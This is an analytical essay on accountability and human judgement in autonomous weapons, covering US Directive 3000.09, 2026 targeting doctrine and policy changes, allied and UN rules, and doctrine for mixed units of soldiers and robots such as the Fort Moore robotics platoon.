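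Still, the number of deaths for which nobody deserves blame could grow if armies use thousands of robots and treat each mistake as an isolated accident. A commander may reasonably call the first unexpected error an accident, but after the tenth error of the same kind, he knows about the danger and is responsible for continuing to use the robot.

### Delegating the decision to kill

Some critics think that leaving the decision to a machine is wrong even if a person is responsible for the result. Ryan reports the claim that people have a "right not to be killed by a machine". In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow makes the related argument that autonomous weapons differ from accepted weapons because using them fails to respect enemy combatants, or even disrespects them. A reply with nearly the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls this difference illusory.

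Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules and that machines can't act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their argument and Sparrow's responsibility gap, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

The disagreement is partly about whether only the outcome matters. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal report the view that an ethical army must also care about how it decides to kill, and the opposing view that if a machine could reliably follow the law, it might be ethically preferable to human fighters, who get tired and angry. A soldier killed by a mine, or by a shell fired at a map reference, also dies without anyone considering him individually. This weakens the claim that killing by robot is uniquely disrespectful, but one could also conclude that killing by mine or shell is disrespectful.

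Requiring approval for each shot largely answers this objection if the operator really considers the target. If she clicks through hundreds of images without looking, she shows the enemy hardly more respect than someone who lays a mine. Directives, signed promises and life-cycle checks don't answer the objection, because they establish who is responsible but still let the robot choose the victim.

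### Whether a robot is a teammate

One trend in warfare that Devitt takes from Ryan is that autonomous systems will become "full partners with human beings" in military missions. Describing humans and machines as a team can draw attention to real coordination problems. Ryan notes that many airliner accidents associated with automation happened when the crew and the flight computer had different goals. For example, the crew might be trying to continue the approach while the computer was trying to abort the landing.

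But treating the machine as a person has dangers. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal warn that operators may become attached to a robot, which changes how they judge risk and defeats the purpose of sending it instead of a soldier. Operators may also expect it to think like a human and so overlook its limits.

The word "teammate" can also make blame harder to assign, because a robot can't accept a share of it as a human teammate can. If an accident report concludes that "the team misidentified the car", readers may blame the only human in the team or assign half of the blame to the robot. This risk is plausible but hasn't been measured. The West Point cadets who tended to see robots as tools might not be misled by the word at all.

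In October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon used by the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Ryan uses the case to ask whether armies should tell soldiers about the risks of working with potentially defective robots. The survivors could have asked a careless gunner to explain himself, but when a cannon malfunctions they have to ask the people who built it, maintained it and decided to use it near them. This would be true even if the army had called the cannon a teammate.

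## Official policy on human judgement over the use of force

An official policy can require a person to approve each attack, or only that someone be held accountable for it afterwards. In the car case, the lieutenant set limits and the robot fired because the operator did not veto the shot. Nobody had approved that shot, but people could still be held accountable for the deaths. Most governments' published rules would allow this arrangement.

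### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre (2023) writes in *NOTEWORTHY* that it was the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. The directive covers armed vehicles, including remotely operated ones, but not mines or unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't apply if an unarmed supply robot runs someone over.

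The central rule of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. For a turret that shoots down rockets, it might be enough for an officer to judge when to switch it on. With a robot at a checkpoint, a person might need to judge every shot. But because the directive sets no minimum level, it is hard to show that anyone has exercised too little judgement.

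The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though even senior officers have thought it did. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise every engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says he was wrong. Pelini was referring to the 2012 version, but the 2023 version also allows weapons that select and engage targets without further input from an operator.

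The confusion continues in a 2026 NOTUS news report, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, in which a defence official cites the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". American forces may keep an operator in the loop in practice, but the directive doesn't require them to.

### Which robots need senior review

The directive imposes its strictest checks on autonomous weapons but not on semi-autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a given model do not. In the car case, the lieutenant allowed the robot to fire at a general class of target, any armed vehicle on the road. The robot therefore counts as an autonomous weapon even though the operator can veto each shot.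 The vehicles in the Fort Knox test waited for a person to order each attack, which suggests they were semi-autonomous.

The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before soldiers use it. The head of research must also approve it at the first review, and the head of acquisition at the second.

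In the first review, the officials check the design and the plans for testing. For example, the weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. The officials also check that its design and planned use take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second review, they look for evidence that the interface, training and doctrine allow people to exercise judgement. Lawyers must review the weapon both times.

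Some operator-supervised autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. One exemption covers weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks and select only materiel (equipment rather than people) as targets. Another covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets, whether or not the attack is sudden or massed. A turret that protects a column of supply robots from drones could therefore be exempt, but it would need senior review if it could also select soldiers as targets.

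These rules give developers a reason to keep a person in charge of selecting targets, because doing so exempts the weapon from senior review. But the exemption doesn't depend on how many errors the operator catches. The directive partly makes up for this by applying its rules on testing, training and interfaces to semi-autonomous weapons too. It also requires senior review of any weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, so a robot that normally needs an operator's approval but can select targets by itself during jamming would still need review.

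The directive also covers when a changed robot needs a new review, which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions leaves open. An approved autonomous weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. An army that moved the platoon's robot from open country to the edge of a town would have to decide whether the change was substantial, and the directive sets no threshold for this.

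The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as recorded in AGORA, covers notification of these waivers.

Outsiders can't easily check how well the reviews work. The Pentagon refused to comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability, law, ethics and security.

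### Testing and the duties of commanders and operators

Every weapon under the directive must undergo realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After the first operational tests, they must check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features.

The directive's definition of failure includes human error and poor interaction between people and machines, as well as jamming and coding mistakes. Developers are therefore responsible for accounting for mistakes that operators can be expected to make. But they only have to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. The directive gives no figure, so officials have to decide how many unintended attacks are acceptable.

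The directive divides the duties of use among several people:

- **The heads of the Army and the other services** must certify that operators have trained to exercise judgement. They must also make sure that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can't do, including when an enemy interferes with it.
- **Combatant commanders**, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or field, must use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing, training and approval.
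- **Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon** must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement.

Suppose the lieutenant uses the robot at dusk, although the testers approved it only for daylight. If he knew about the limit, he has probably failed to take appropriate care. If nobody told him, the service that trained him may have failed in its duty, and his combatant commander's forces are still using the robot outside its tested conditions. The directive doesn't rank these failures or set a punishment. A prosecutor could use a breach as evidence of dereliction of duty, but the victims' family cannot bring a claim under the directive.

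The official quoted by NOTUS put responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the human operator and the chain of command, not on the software. That statement is narrower than the directive because it leaves out the people who designed, tested and approved the weapon. Investigators who relied on it alone could make the operator a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures the operator had little control over.

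### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US military revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. The doctrine contains the official procedures American forces use to choose what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the revised version, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report.

The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions. A new chapter covers future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries may require completely autonomous systems.

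If these "actions" include firing, commanders would go from approving attacks to being able to veto them. But targeting also includes less dangerous actions, such as sending a drone to look at a building, and the published quotations don't show which actions the chapter means. The chapter describes the future, so it isn't evidence that commanders may already let AI start attacks.

Other parts of the doctrine warn against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and an appendix says automation is no replacement for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions that use AI, but Bloomberg found it doesn't provide them.

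The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This could accurately describe present practice without contradicting the chapter on the future. The public cannot easily check it, because the latest publicly available version of the doctrine dates from 2018.

### The overdue update to Directive 3000.09

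On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a yearly review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) points out that the directive has never before had a fixed schedule for revision.

The Pentagon had not published the update by the end of September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's summary of a Washington Post investigation. It doesn't seem to have published it since, so we can't tell whether the new version will keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the 2023 version is still the best public guide to American policy.

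The memorandum contains only general hints about human judgement over the use of force. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". AI systems must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system whose operator can veto its actions might meet that definition. A separate passage makes commanders accountable, but it concerns privacy, free speech and other civil liberties rather than the use of force.

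The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that soldiers depend on, or significantly change it without official knowledge and approval. The requirement followed a dispute with Anthropic, an American AI company. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Anthropic wanted contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic sued after the government tried to stop federal agencies from using its products and to label it a supply chain risk.

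A rule like this would move some responsibility from the company to the state. A manufacturer that can't stop the army from using a robot near a town has a good argument that it shouldn't be held responsible for that choice. Officials who must approve significant changes to the robot's software would also find it harder to claim that an update surprised them. The company would still be responsible for faults it hid.

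Critics also want the update to revise the definitions. *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. In a mixed team, a drone might find a target, software on a server select it and a ground robot fire, so no single machine both selects and engages the target. A reviewer who looked at each machine separately could miss how autonomous the whole team was. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest update.

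Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026 (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today, 2026), but a panel's approval doesn't make them law.

### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its rules for military AI in 2024 in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for ensuring that it follows the ministry's ethical principles for AI. One of these principles requires clear human responsibility for AI systems and defined means of human control throughout their life cycles.

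Making a senior officer responsible for an organisation's management of AI comes close to naming one person who must notice when small faults are adding up. If every project team assumed that another had tested the robot at dusk, that officer would be an obvious person to question. But the officer doesn't decide on attacks, for which the commander and operator remain answerable under military and criminal law.

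Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack. However, the Ministry of Defence has said it doesn't intend to develop fully autonomous weapons.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. They require appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility to ensure accountability. People must also be able to switch off or disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles leave each member state to decide whether responsibility falls on the operator, the commander or someone else. An American and a British platoon working together could therefore both follow them while assigning responsibility for their robots differently.

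In 2019 Australia presented its "system of control" to the UN weapons talks. The system divides control among the people responsible for legal review, testing, training, orders and rules of engagement, and soldiers remain answerable under ordinary military law. The advantage is that people at one step may catch a mistake made at the step before. Like the other policies, though, it would allow a robot to fire within limits that people had set earlier.

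### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This principle applies throughout a weapon's life. The guiding principles are not legally binding, and a state can retain human responsibility without having anyone approve each shot.

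In 2026 a group of government experts had to agree on elements of a possible international instrument. The United Nations' *Provisional agenda* (2026) for its meetings specified that this was "without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a treaty or a voluntary text. The campaign group Article 36 said the draft rules aimed to preserve "appropriate human judgement and control", but criticised them for not banning autonomous weapons that target people.

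The group reached consensus on a non-binding text in early September, only after the United States and Russia had spent about 15 hours of the last day pressing for changes. According to Adevărul's summary of the investigation, each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the amendments. The UN had turned off its cameras and asked campaigners to leave the room.

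The most important deletion for armed robots was a requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same investigation, adds that the requirements for systems to work "predictably" and "reliably" were also deleted. The verification requirement was the closest the draft came to requiring approval of individual attacks, but verifying a target is not quite the same as approving an attack on it. A person could confirm that an object was a tank and leave the robot to choose when to fire, by which time the crew might be surrendering.

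According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that can't comply. By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members (about 55%).

A majority was not enough because the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. The convention's members then met in Geneva for five days in November. Several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and the final negotiations ran past 4 a.m.

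On 21 November 2026 the members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. The group can also recommend the instrument's legal status, and a binding protocol remains possible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement", according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. The UN secretary-general, however, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately.

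### Whether existing law is enough

Brazil, Ireland and several African states are among the supporters of a treaty, and the Reuters journalist Le Poidevin reports that they want safeguards to ensure meaningful human control. Russia, India and Turkey are among the states that consider existing law sufficient. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgement even in the non-binding text.

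Opponents of a new treaty have a reasonable case. International humanitarian law already covers attacks with any weapon, including new robots. A rule that required human approval for every shot could also ban defences against rockets that arrive too fast for a person to respond. If software later became better than people at recognising civilians, a treaty written now might require the method that is more dangerous to them.

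Existing law does not settle important disputes, such as those over honest mistakes and recklessness. No international body checks weapons reviews, and the Pentagon's reviews are secret. National guidelines can fill some of these gaps, but a government can change them at any time, as the American memorandum shows. A treaty could make an exception for defences against rockets, so these defences are a better argument against a badly written treaty than against any treaty.

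A treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Supporters could avoid the need for consensus by negotiating one outside the convention, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined that ban. A strict treaty without them might influence their allies and manufacturers, but it wouldn't directly control their robots.

### Approving an attack or answering for it

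None of these texts generally requires a person to approve each attack, so they differ mainly in whom they make answerable and how precisely.

| Text | Must a person approve each attack? | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must take appropriate care |
| US targeting doctrine, as reported | No such rule reported | Commanders answer for attacks in their area |
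| British policy and JSP 936 | No | People must be involved in a way that suits the context, and a senior officer answers for AI ethics |
| NATO principles | No | Human responsibility must be clear |
| Australia's system of control | No | People exercise control at each step from legal review to use |
| UN guiding principles, 2019 | No | Humans must retain responsibility |
| UN experts' text, September 2026 | No, after the deletion of a check on targets | Human judgement and control must ensure compliance with the law |

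An army can still use its orders to impose a stricter rule than national policy requires. A commander could require approval for every shot near a town but allow the robot to fire within preset limits in an empty valley. Mission orders may therefore matter more than the national policy. They are also easier to change, so an investigator would need to see the version in force at the time of the incident.

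The ICRC's proposal would restrict attacks on people more than any of these texts. It would impose a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and restrict the rest. A robot could then shoot down a drone by itself, but a person would have to select an enemy rifleman as a target. The ban might not have saved the family in the car case, because the robot was set to fire at armed vehicles. Their safety would have depended on the restrictions on other autonomous weapons, such as limits on where an army may use them.

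## Doctrine proposed for units of soldiers and robots

Doctrine is an army's written guidance on how its units organise and fight, and it shapes commanders' orders. Armies are still developing doctrine for units of soldiers and robots, mostly through experiments.

### Robots make first contact

The US Army wants "integrated formations" that combine soldiers with robotic and autonomous vehicles. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025), an article in the Army's *Infantry* magazine, describes two ideas from senior leaders that guide the plan. The first is that machines will not replace people, but the right mix of the two can improve a unit. The second is that robots, not soldiers, should make first contact with the enemy, so that the Army never again will "trade blood for first contact" (quoted in Judson, 2023, *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans*).

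Soldiers often discover a hidden machine gun when it shoots at them. If a robot goes first and draws its fire, the soldiers behind it learn where the gun is and can attack it, avoid it or call for artillery. They benefit even if the enemy destroys the robot. But a patient enemy could let the robot pass and wait for the soldiers.

When a robot enters a village ahead of the soldiers, someone watching its camera from a distance has to judge who the residents are. The Army says people will keep making such critical decisions. In a 2026 obstacle-breaching experiment at Fort Bragg, for example, an anti-drone turret needed a person's authorisation to fire, according to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026).

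### The robotics platoon at Fort Moore

In September 2023 the Army chose its only dedicated experimental force, an infantry company at Fort Moore, Georgia, to set up its first robotics platoon. Infantry soldiers filled all 18 posts.

| Part of the platoon | Soldiers | Main equipment |
|---|---:|---|
| Headquarters | 4 | Two light vehicles, so that the platoon leader and platoon sergeant can work in different places |
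| Air section | 5 | A reconnaissance drone, an armed drone that drops munitions, and munitions that circle before they strike |
| Ground section | 9 | Three ORIGIN robots, robot dogs and two small drones |

The ORIGIN is an experimental version of the Army's transport robot. In the platoon it typically carried a machine gun, but it can instead carry a camera mast, a smoke generator or a drone on a cable. Each ORIGIN had an operator and a team leader, who was also its gunner, so three robots took six soldiers. Two more soldiers operated the robot dogs, which carried no weapons, and a staff sergeant led the section.

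This arrangement makes it fairly easy to establish who drove a robot and who fired its gun. But a team leader who is aiming the gun has less attention for the operator's driving or for messages about friendly soldiers nearby.

The drones work furthest forward, the ground robots come next and the soldiers follow. Planners mark a line for each group on the map. The platoon leader is responsible for where all the robots go, following guidance from the company or battalion commander the platoon supports. During an attack, the leader of the ground section controls the ORIGINs much as an infantry leader controls machine guns, by setting rates of fire and keeping the enemy position under continuous fire. The dog operators can join the first squad entering a building and use the dogs to look behind a wall or up the stairs.

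The soldiers learned to operate all the equipment in a week and mastered it, including fixing faults, in about two. They then practised the timing of attacks without troops before facing an opponent free to act as he chose. In March 2024 the platoon joined a cavalry squadron and a parachute battalion for exercises at the National Training Center in California.

Soldiers in the leading rifle platoon there often opened fire too early, before the robots could draw the enemy's fire. Infantry are not used to waiting while a robot approaches the enemy, and they don't learn to do so just by receiving new equipment. Commanders also had to prevent the many radios, drones and robots from jamming one another, and to keep the robots charged.

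The ground robots couldn't work far from their operators unless a drone relayed the signal, so Young and Winstead want the platoon to have an extra drone as a relay. They report that in the exercises the air section destroyed entire enemy platoons before any soldier fired, and that the ground robots drew fire away from soldiers. But they say the ground robots still need to be tougher, better powered and easier to control at a distance. They give no loss figures and no comparison with the same units fighting without robots, so the exercises are better evidence of how to organise such a platoon than of how much the robots help.

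### From one platoon to new commands

The next step in early 2025 was to give prototype equipment to two regular units. The Army has since cancelled its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, but in a memo of 1 October 2026 the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, included combat vehicles among the autonomous systems that the Army should buy and field by fiscal year 2028. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the list also includes systems for reconnaissance, clearing obstacles and working beside crewed vehicles.

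Telle also ordered the creation of the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM), which a three-star general will lead. The command's first task is to develop autonomous units for the Army's corps, its largest field formations. One corps will test an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company and another an autonomous breaching company, according to Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army’s FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command*.

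The Army is simultaneously trying several ways to organise mixed units. The Fort Moore platoon is a specialist unit that a battalion can use whole or split up. Under Telle's memo, all suitable units would also gain drone and robotics specialists. The corps will test entire companies built around autonomous systems.

Each option affects how well the commander knows the robots. A company commander who borrows a specialist platoon may barely know its machines, so he depends on the platoon leader to explain their limits. If the specialists belong to his own company, he can train with them regularly, but a small team may have nobody to replace its only expert.

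In a smaller trial in November 2026, soldiers in Hawaii tested ground robots from six companies for carrying supplies and evacuating casualties. An officer cited in MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* said that moving one wounded soldier can take four others. A robot that could do the same job with one operator would free three of them for other work. But some of the robots coped poorly with the terrain or carried their loads too high to be stable. The Army plans to try improved versions in missions designed with the units that would use them.

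Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer would lead it, and each service would set up its own component command under it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would have its own staff, budget and authority to buy equipment, and would support the regional commanders who lead American forces in areas such as the Pacific.

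These powers need an act of Congress. The Pentagon aims to establish AutoWarCom by October 2027, but support for it in the annual defence bill looked tenuous in December 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Telle's memo doesn't explain how FASCOM would fit into the new structure.

The new US Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom) could make it less clear who is responsible for preparing operators. Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, the heads of the services must certify that operators have trained properly. Ryan's *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes the Pentagon's plan to give the command its own budget and have it create dedicated career paths for officers and enlisted personnel. If the command shapes soldiers' careers and chooses their robots, the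 rules should specify whether its commander or the head of the Army certifies their training.

Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also wants to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat. Combat can reveal problems that no exercise would. But if the unit using a robot is also testing it, nearby soldiers and civilians bear the risk of the test, and the commander needs to know which of the robot's functions are not yet proven reliable.

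### Four stages of command

Dave Rowland, a retired colonel, and Brian Hester, a retired command sergeant major, argued in September 2026 that a brigade can't use robots widely if a soldier has to control each one continuously. They expect soldiers to progress from operating single systems to supervising several, then coordinating mixed teams, and finally commanding autonomous formations through mission command.

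To compare responsibility across the four stages, suppose that at each one an armed robot in a wood fires on a friendly patrol that has strayed into its area. The conclusions below about who is responsible are inferences from what each person does at that stage.

**Operating single systems.** One crew drives the robot and fires its gun, as in the ORIGIN teams. The gunner has to explain why he mistook the patrol for the enemy, and his superior has to say whether the crew knew a patrol was nearby.

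When one operator supervises several robots, they drive and search by themselves, and she approves their shots. She is responsible for checking each target as carefully as she can while supervising the other robots. The commander is responsible for how many robots she has to supervise, and the testers are responsible for any claim that she can manage that number.

**Coordinating mixed teams.** A unit's leader now directs robots and soldiers as parts of one plan. If a robot accidentally shoots a soldier on patrol, the cause may be that the robot's boundary overlapped with the patrol's route, or that the patrol set off early. The unit's leader is responsible for setting the boundaries and timing, and the patrol leader for keeping to them. The operator who approved the shot still has to explain that decision.

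**Commanding autonomous formations.** The commander sets a purpose and limits, and the robots choose their own positions and targets within those limits. If a robot in a wood shoots friendly soldiers by accident, nobody placed it there or approved the shot. The commander is responsible for the area, the time and the permitted targets. The staff are responsible for correctly turning the commander's intentions into settings, and the testers for any claim that the robots could recognise friendly soldiers. If they all did their work well, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the accident.

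Armies will not necessarily go through these stages in order. The Fort Moore platoon coordinated robots with riflemen while its soldiers still operated each robot individually. An army could also supervise several supply robots but keep a separate crew for every armed one.

The evidence for the early stages is much stronger than for the last. Ukrainian crews still steer most of their ground robots, and the Army Research Laboratory's simulation with 13 soldiers tested one small formation rather than a brigade. Another study by the laboratory, on autonomous reconnaissance, found that trust, communications, shared understanding and mental workload need more research.

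Rowland and Hester want brigades to start training with large numbers of robots before the technology is perfect, so they find failures at home. This seems sensible because commanders can't set good limits for machines they have rarely used. The training should include failed communication links and wrong identifications, or soldiers will learn to rely on robots that work only in easy conditions.

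### Whether mission command can extend to robots

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces mission command to the Prussian *Auftragstaktik* and argues that a superior should centralise only the intent, because centralising anything more conflicts with the original idea.

Rowland and Hester's proposal is attractive because a commander can't direct a robot's every movement when the enemy jams the link. The robot needs instructions that still make sense without further contact, and mission command solves this problem for soldiers.

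Suppose a captain orders a sergeant to hold a bridge until noon so that a medical convoy can cross. At ten o'clock the sergeant sees the convoy cross another bridge upstream. His radio is dead, but he knows why he was holding the first bridge, so he moves to protect the second. A robot given only the instruction "hold the bridge until noon" would stay where it was unless someone had foreseen this case.

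Better software might infer the purpose from the order's wording and follow the convoy. It would also need to infer what the captain left unsaid, such as that he wouldn't want the bridge held by firing over a crowd of refugees. Software could improve at this too, so a robot's poor grasp of intent may not be a permanent objection.

Accountability is a more lasting problem. The sergeant can object to a bad order, explain his decision afterwards and face a court martial. When the captain delegates to him, the sergeant becomes answerable too, and the captain remains answerable for his own orders and for choosing the sergeant. Delegating to a robot makes nobody else answerable. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* accordingly says that commanders assign authorities to autonomous systems but keep all responsibility for the mission. That is a reasonable rule for operational responsibility,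 but a manufacturer that hid a fault would still share the blame.

Trust in robots also differs from trust in soldiers. A captain learns over months how a sergeant behaves under pressure, and that behavior doesn't change overnight, but a software update can suddenly change how every robot in the company behaves.

Identical robots also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three sergeants each have a 10% chance of mistaking a farmhouse for an enemy post. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three get it wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Three robots that run the same software and see the farmhouse from the same side could all get it wrong almost one time in ten. Sending more robots may therefore reduce the risk of a mistake much less than the commander expects.

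The proposal also contradicts itself. To use an armed robot safely, a commander has to fix its area, targets, timing and fallback behaviour in advance. The robot may choose its own path between trees, but its orders are more detailed than those a sergeant receives. This is far too much centralisation under the strict definition of mission command.

Using the term "commander's intent" for a robot's orders could mislead people after an accident, even if the orders work. If investigators conclude that a robot "exceeded the commander's intent", they make it sound like a disobedient soldier, when someone set poor limits for it or approved unreliable software.

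It seems better to apply mission command only down to the last human in the chain. The captain tells the lieutenant what to achieve, and the lieutenant decides whether and how to use robots. The lieutenant or the operator then gives the robots precise tasks and limits. The Fort Moore platoon worked roughly this way, since its leader followed his superior's guidance but decided where the robots went. This approach gives up some of the speed that Rowland and Hester hope for, because every group of robots still needs someone to turn the captain's purpose into instructions.

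### British and Australian plans

The British Army's plans emphasize large numbers of cheap machines more than the American plans do. British, German and Dutch units have tested new equipment alongside the experimental company at Fort Moore, so the three armies can learn directly from the American experience.

British and Australian forces have strong traditions of mission command. In its article *Military command and control evolution in an age of human machine teaming*, the consultancy Nous Group expects the core of mission command to survive, but warns that algorithms and autonomous systems may shape events before a commander has formed an intention. For example, if software has already sent robots to the northern road, a commander may plan an attack there simply because the robots are in place.

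The Australian Army launched its Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy in 2018 to take advantage of expected advances in AI. The strategy depends on integrating soldiers with autonomous systems. *From Tools to Teammates*, a paper published by the army's research centre, examines whether that integration fits the army's existing culture and practices. It draws on interviews with serving officers and focuses on command and control. Its premise is that the results will depend on how soldiers choose to use the systems as well as on what the technology can do.

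The American exercises support that view, because the riflemen who fired too early were acting as they would have without robots in front of them. Officers' habits could cause trouble too. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that a culture of centralising decisions may be a main reason why some armed forces struggle with mission command. Live video from robots could make this worse, because a colonel who can see what a lieutenant sees may be tempted to give the lieutenant's orders for him. A colonel who does this should also take responsibility for the result, even if the lieutenant's name is still on the plan.

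An officer with the opposite habit might give a robot as much freedom as a good sergeant. Training has to correct both habits, and an officer may need to give his soldiers more freedom than his robots on the same day.

The Australian paper *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence RASAI Capability* also argues that rapid modification in response to recent operations must be a core requirement for robots, because the side that adapts faster has the advantage. This is convincing for a robot whose radio the enemy has just learned to jam. Changing the software that recognises targets is riskier, because each change can make earlier tests and the operators' experience less reliable. An army could let units change radios, mounts and routes themselves but require new tests before they use new targeting software.

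### What an order for a mixed unit should state

The standard American order has five paragraphs, which cover the situation, the mission, its execution, supplies, and command and communications. A mixed unit could keep this format, but some of the contents would be new. The table gives an example for a robot, armed with a machine gun, that watches a farm track at night.

| Item | Example | Status |
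|---|---|---|
| Task and purpose | Watch the track until 06:00 so that the company can cross it safely | Existing |
| Limits | Stay north of the stream and 100 metres from any building | Existing in principle; Fort Moore added map lines for robots |
| Supervisor | Corporal Reed, then Private Shah; no other robot while the gun is on | Chain of command exists; a named supervisor and relief for each robot is a proposal |
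| Fallback behaviour | Stop and hold fire; after ten minutes, reverse to where the link last worked | Proposal |
| Authority to fire | Sergeant Cole approves each shot, at armed vehicles only | Existing rules of engagement; the method of control for each robot is a proposal |
| Records | Keep video, commands, settings and software version | Proposal |

The purpose is mainly for the people. If the company crosses early, Corporal Reed knows the task is finished and can bring the robot back. The robot needs the time, the boundary and the distance from buildings in a form its software can use. Someone should check that the software has interpreted them correctly before the robot leaves.

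An order has to name a robot's supervisor and a relief who takes over when the supervisor sleeps or is wounded. If one unit lends a robot to another, the order also has to state who may move it and who may withdraw it. At Fort Moore, that authority depended on the support relationship between the robotics platoon and the unit it was helping. Ordinary orders already define such relationships, so they need only a small addition.

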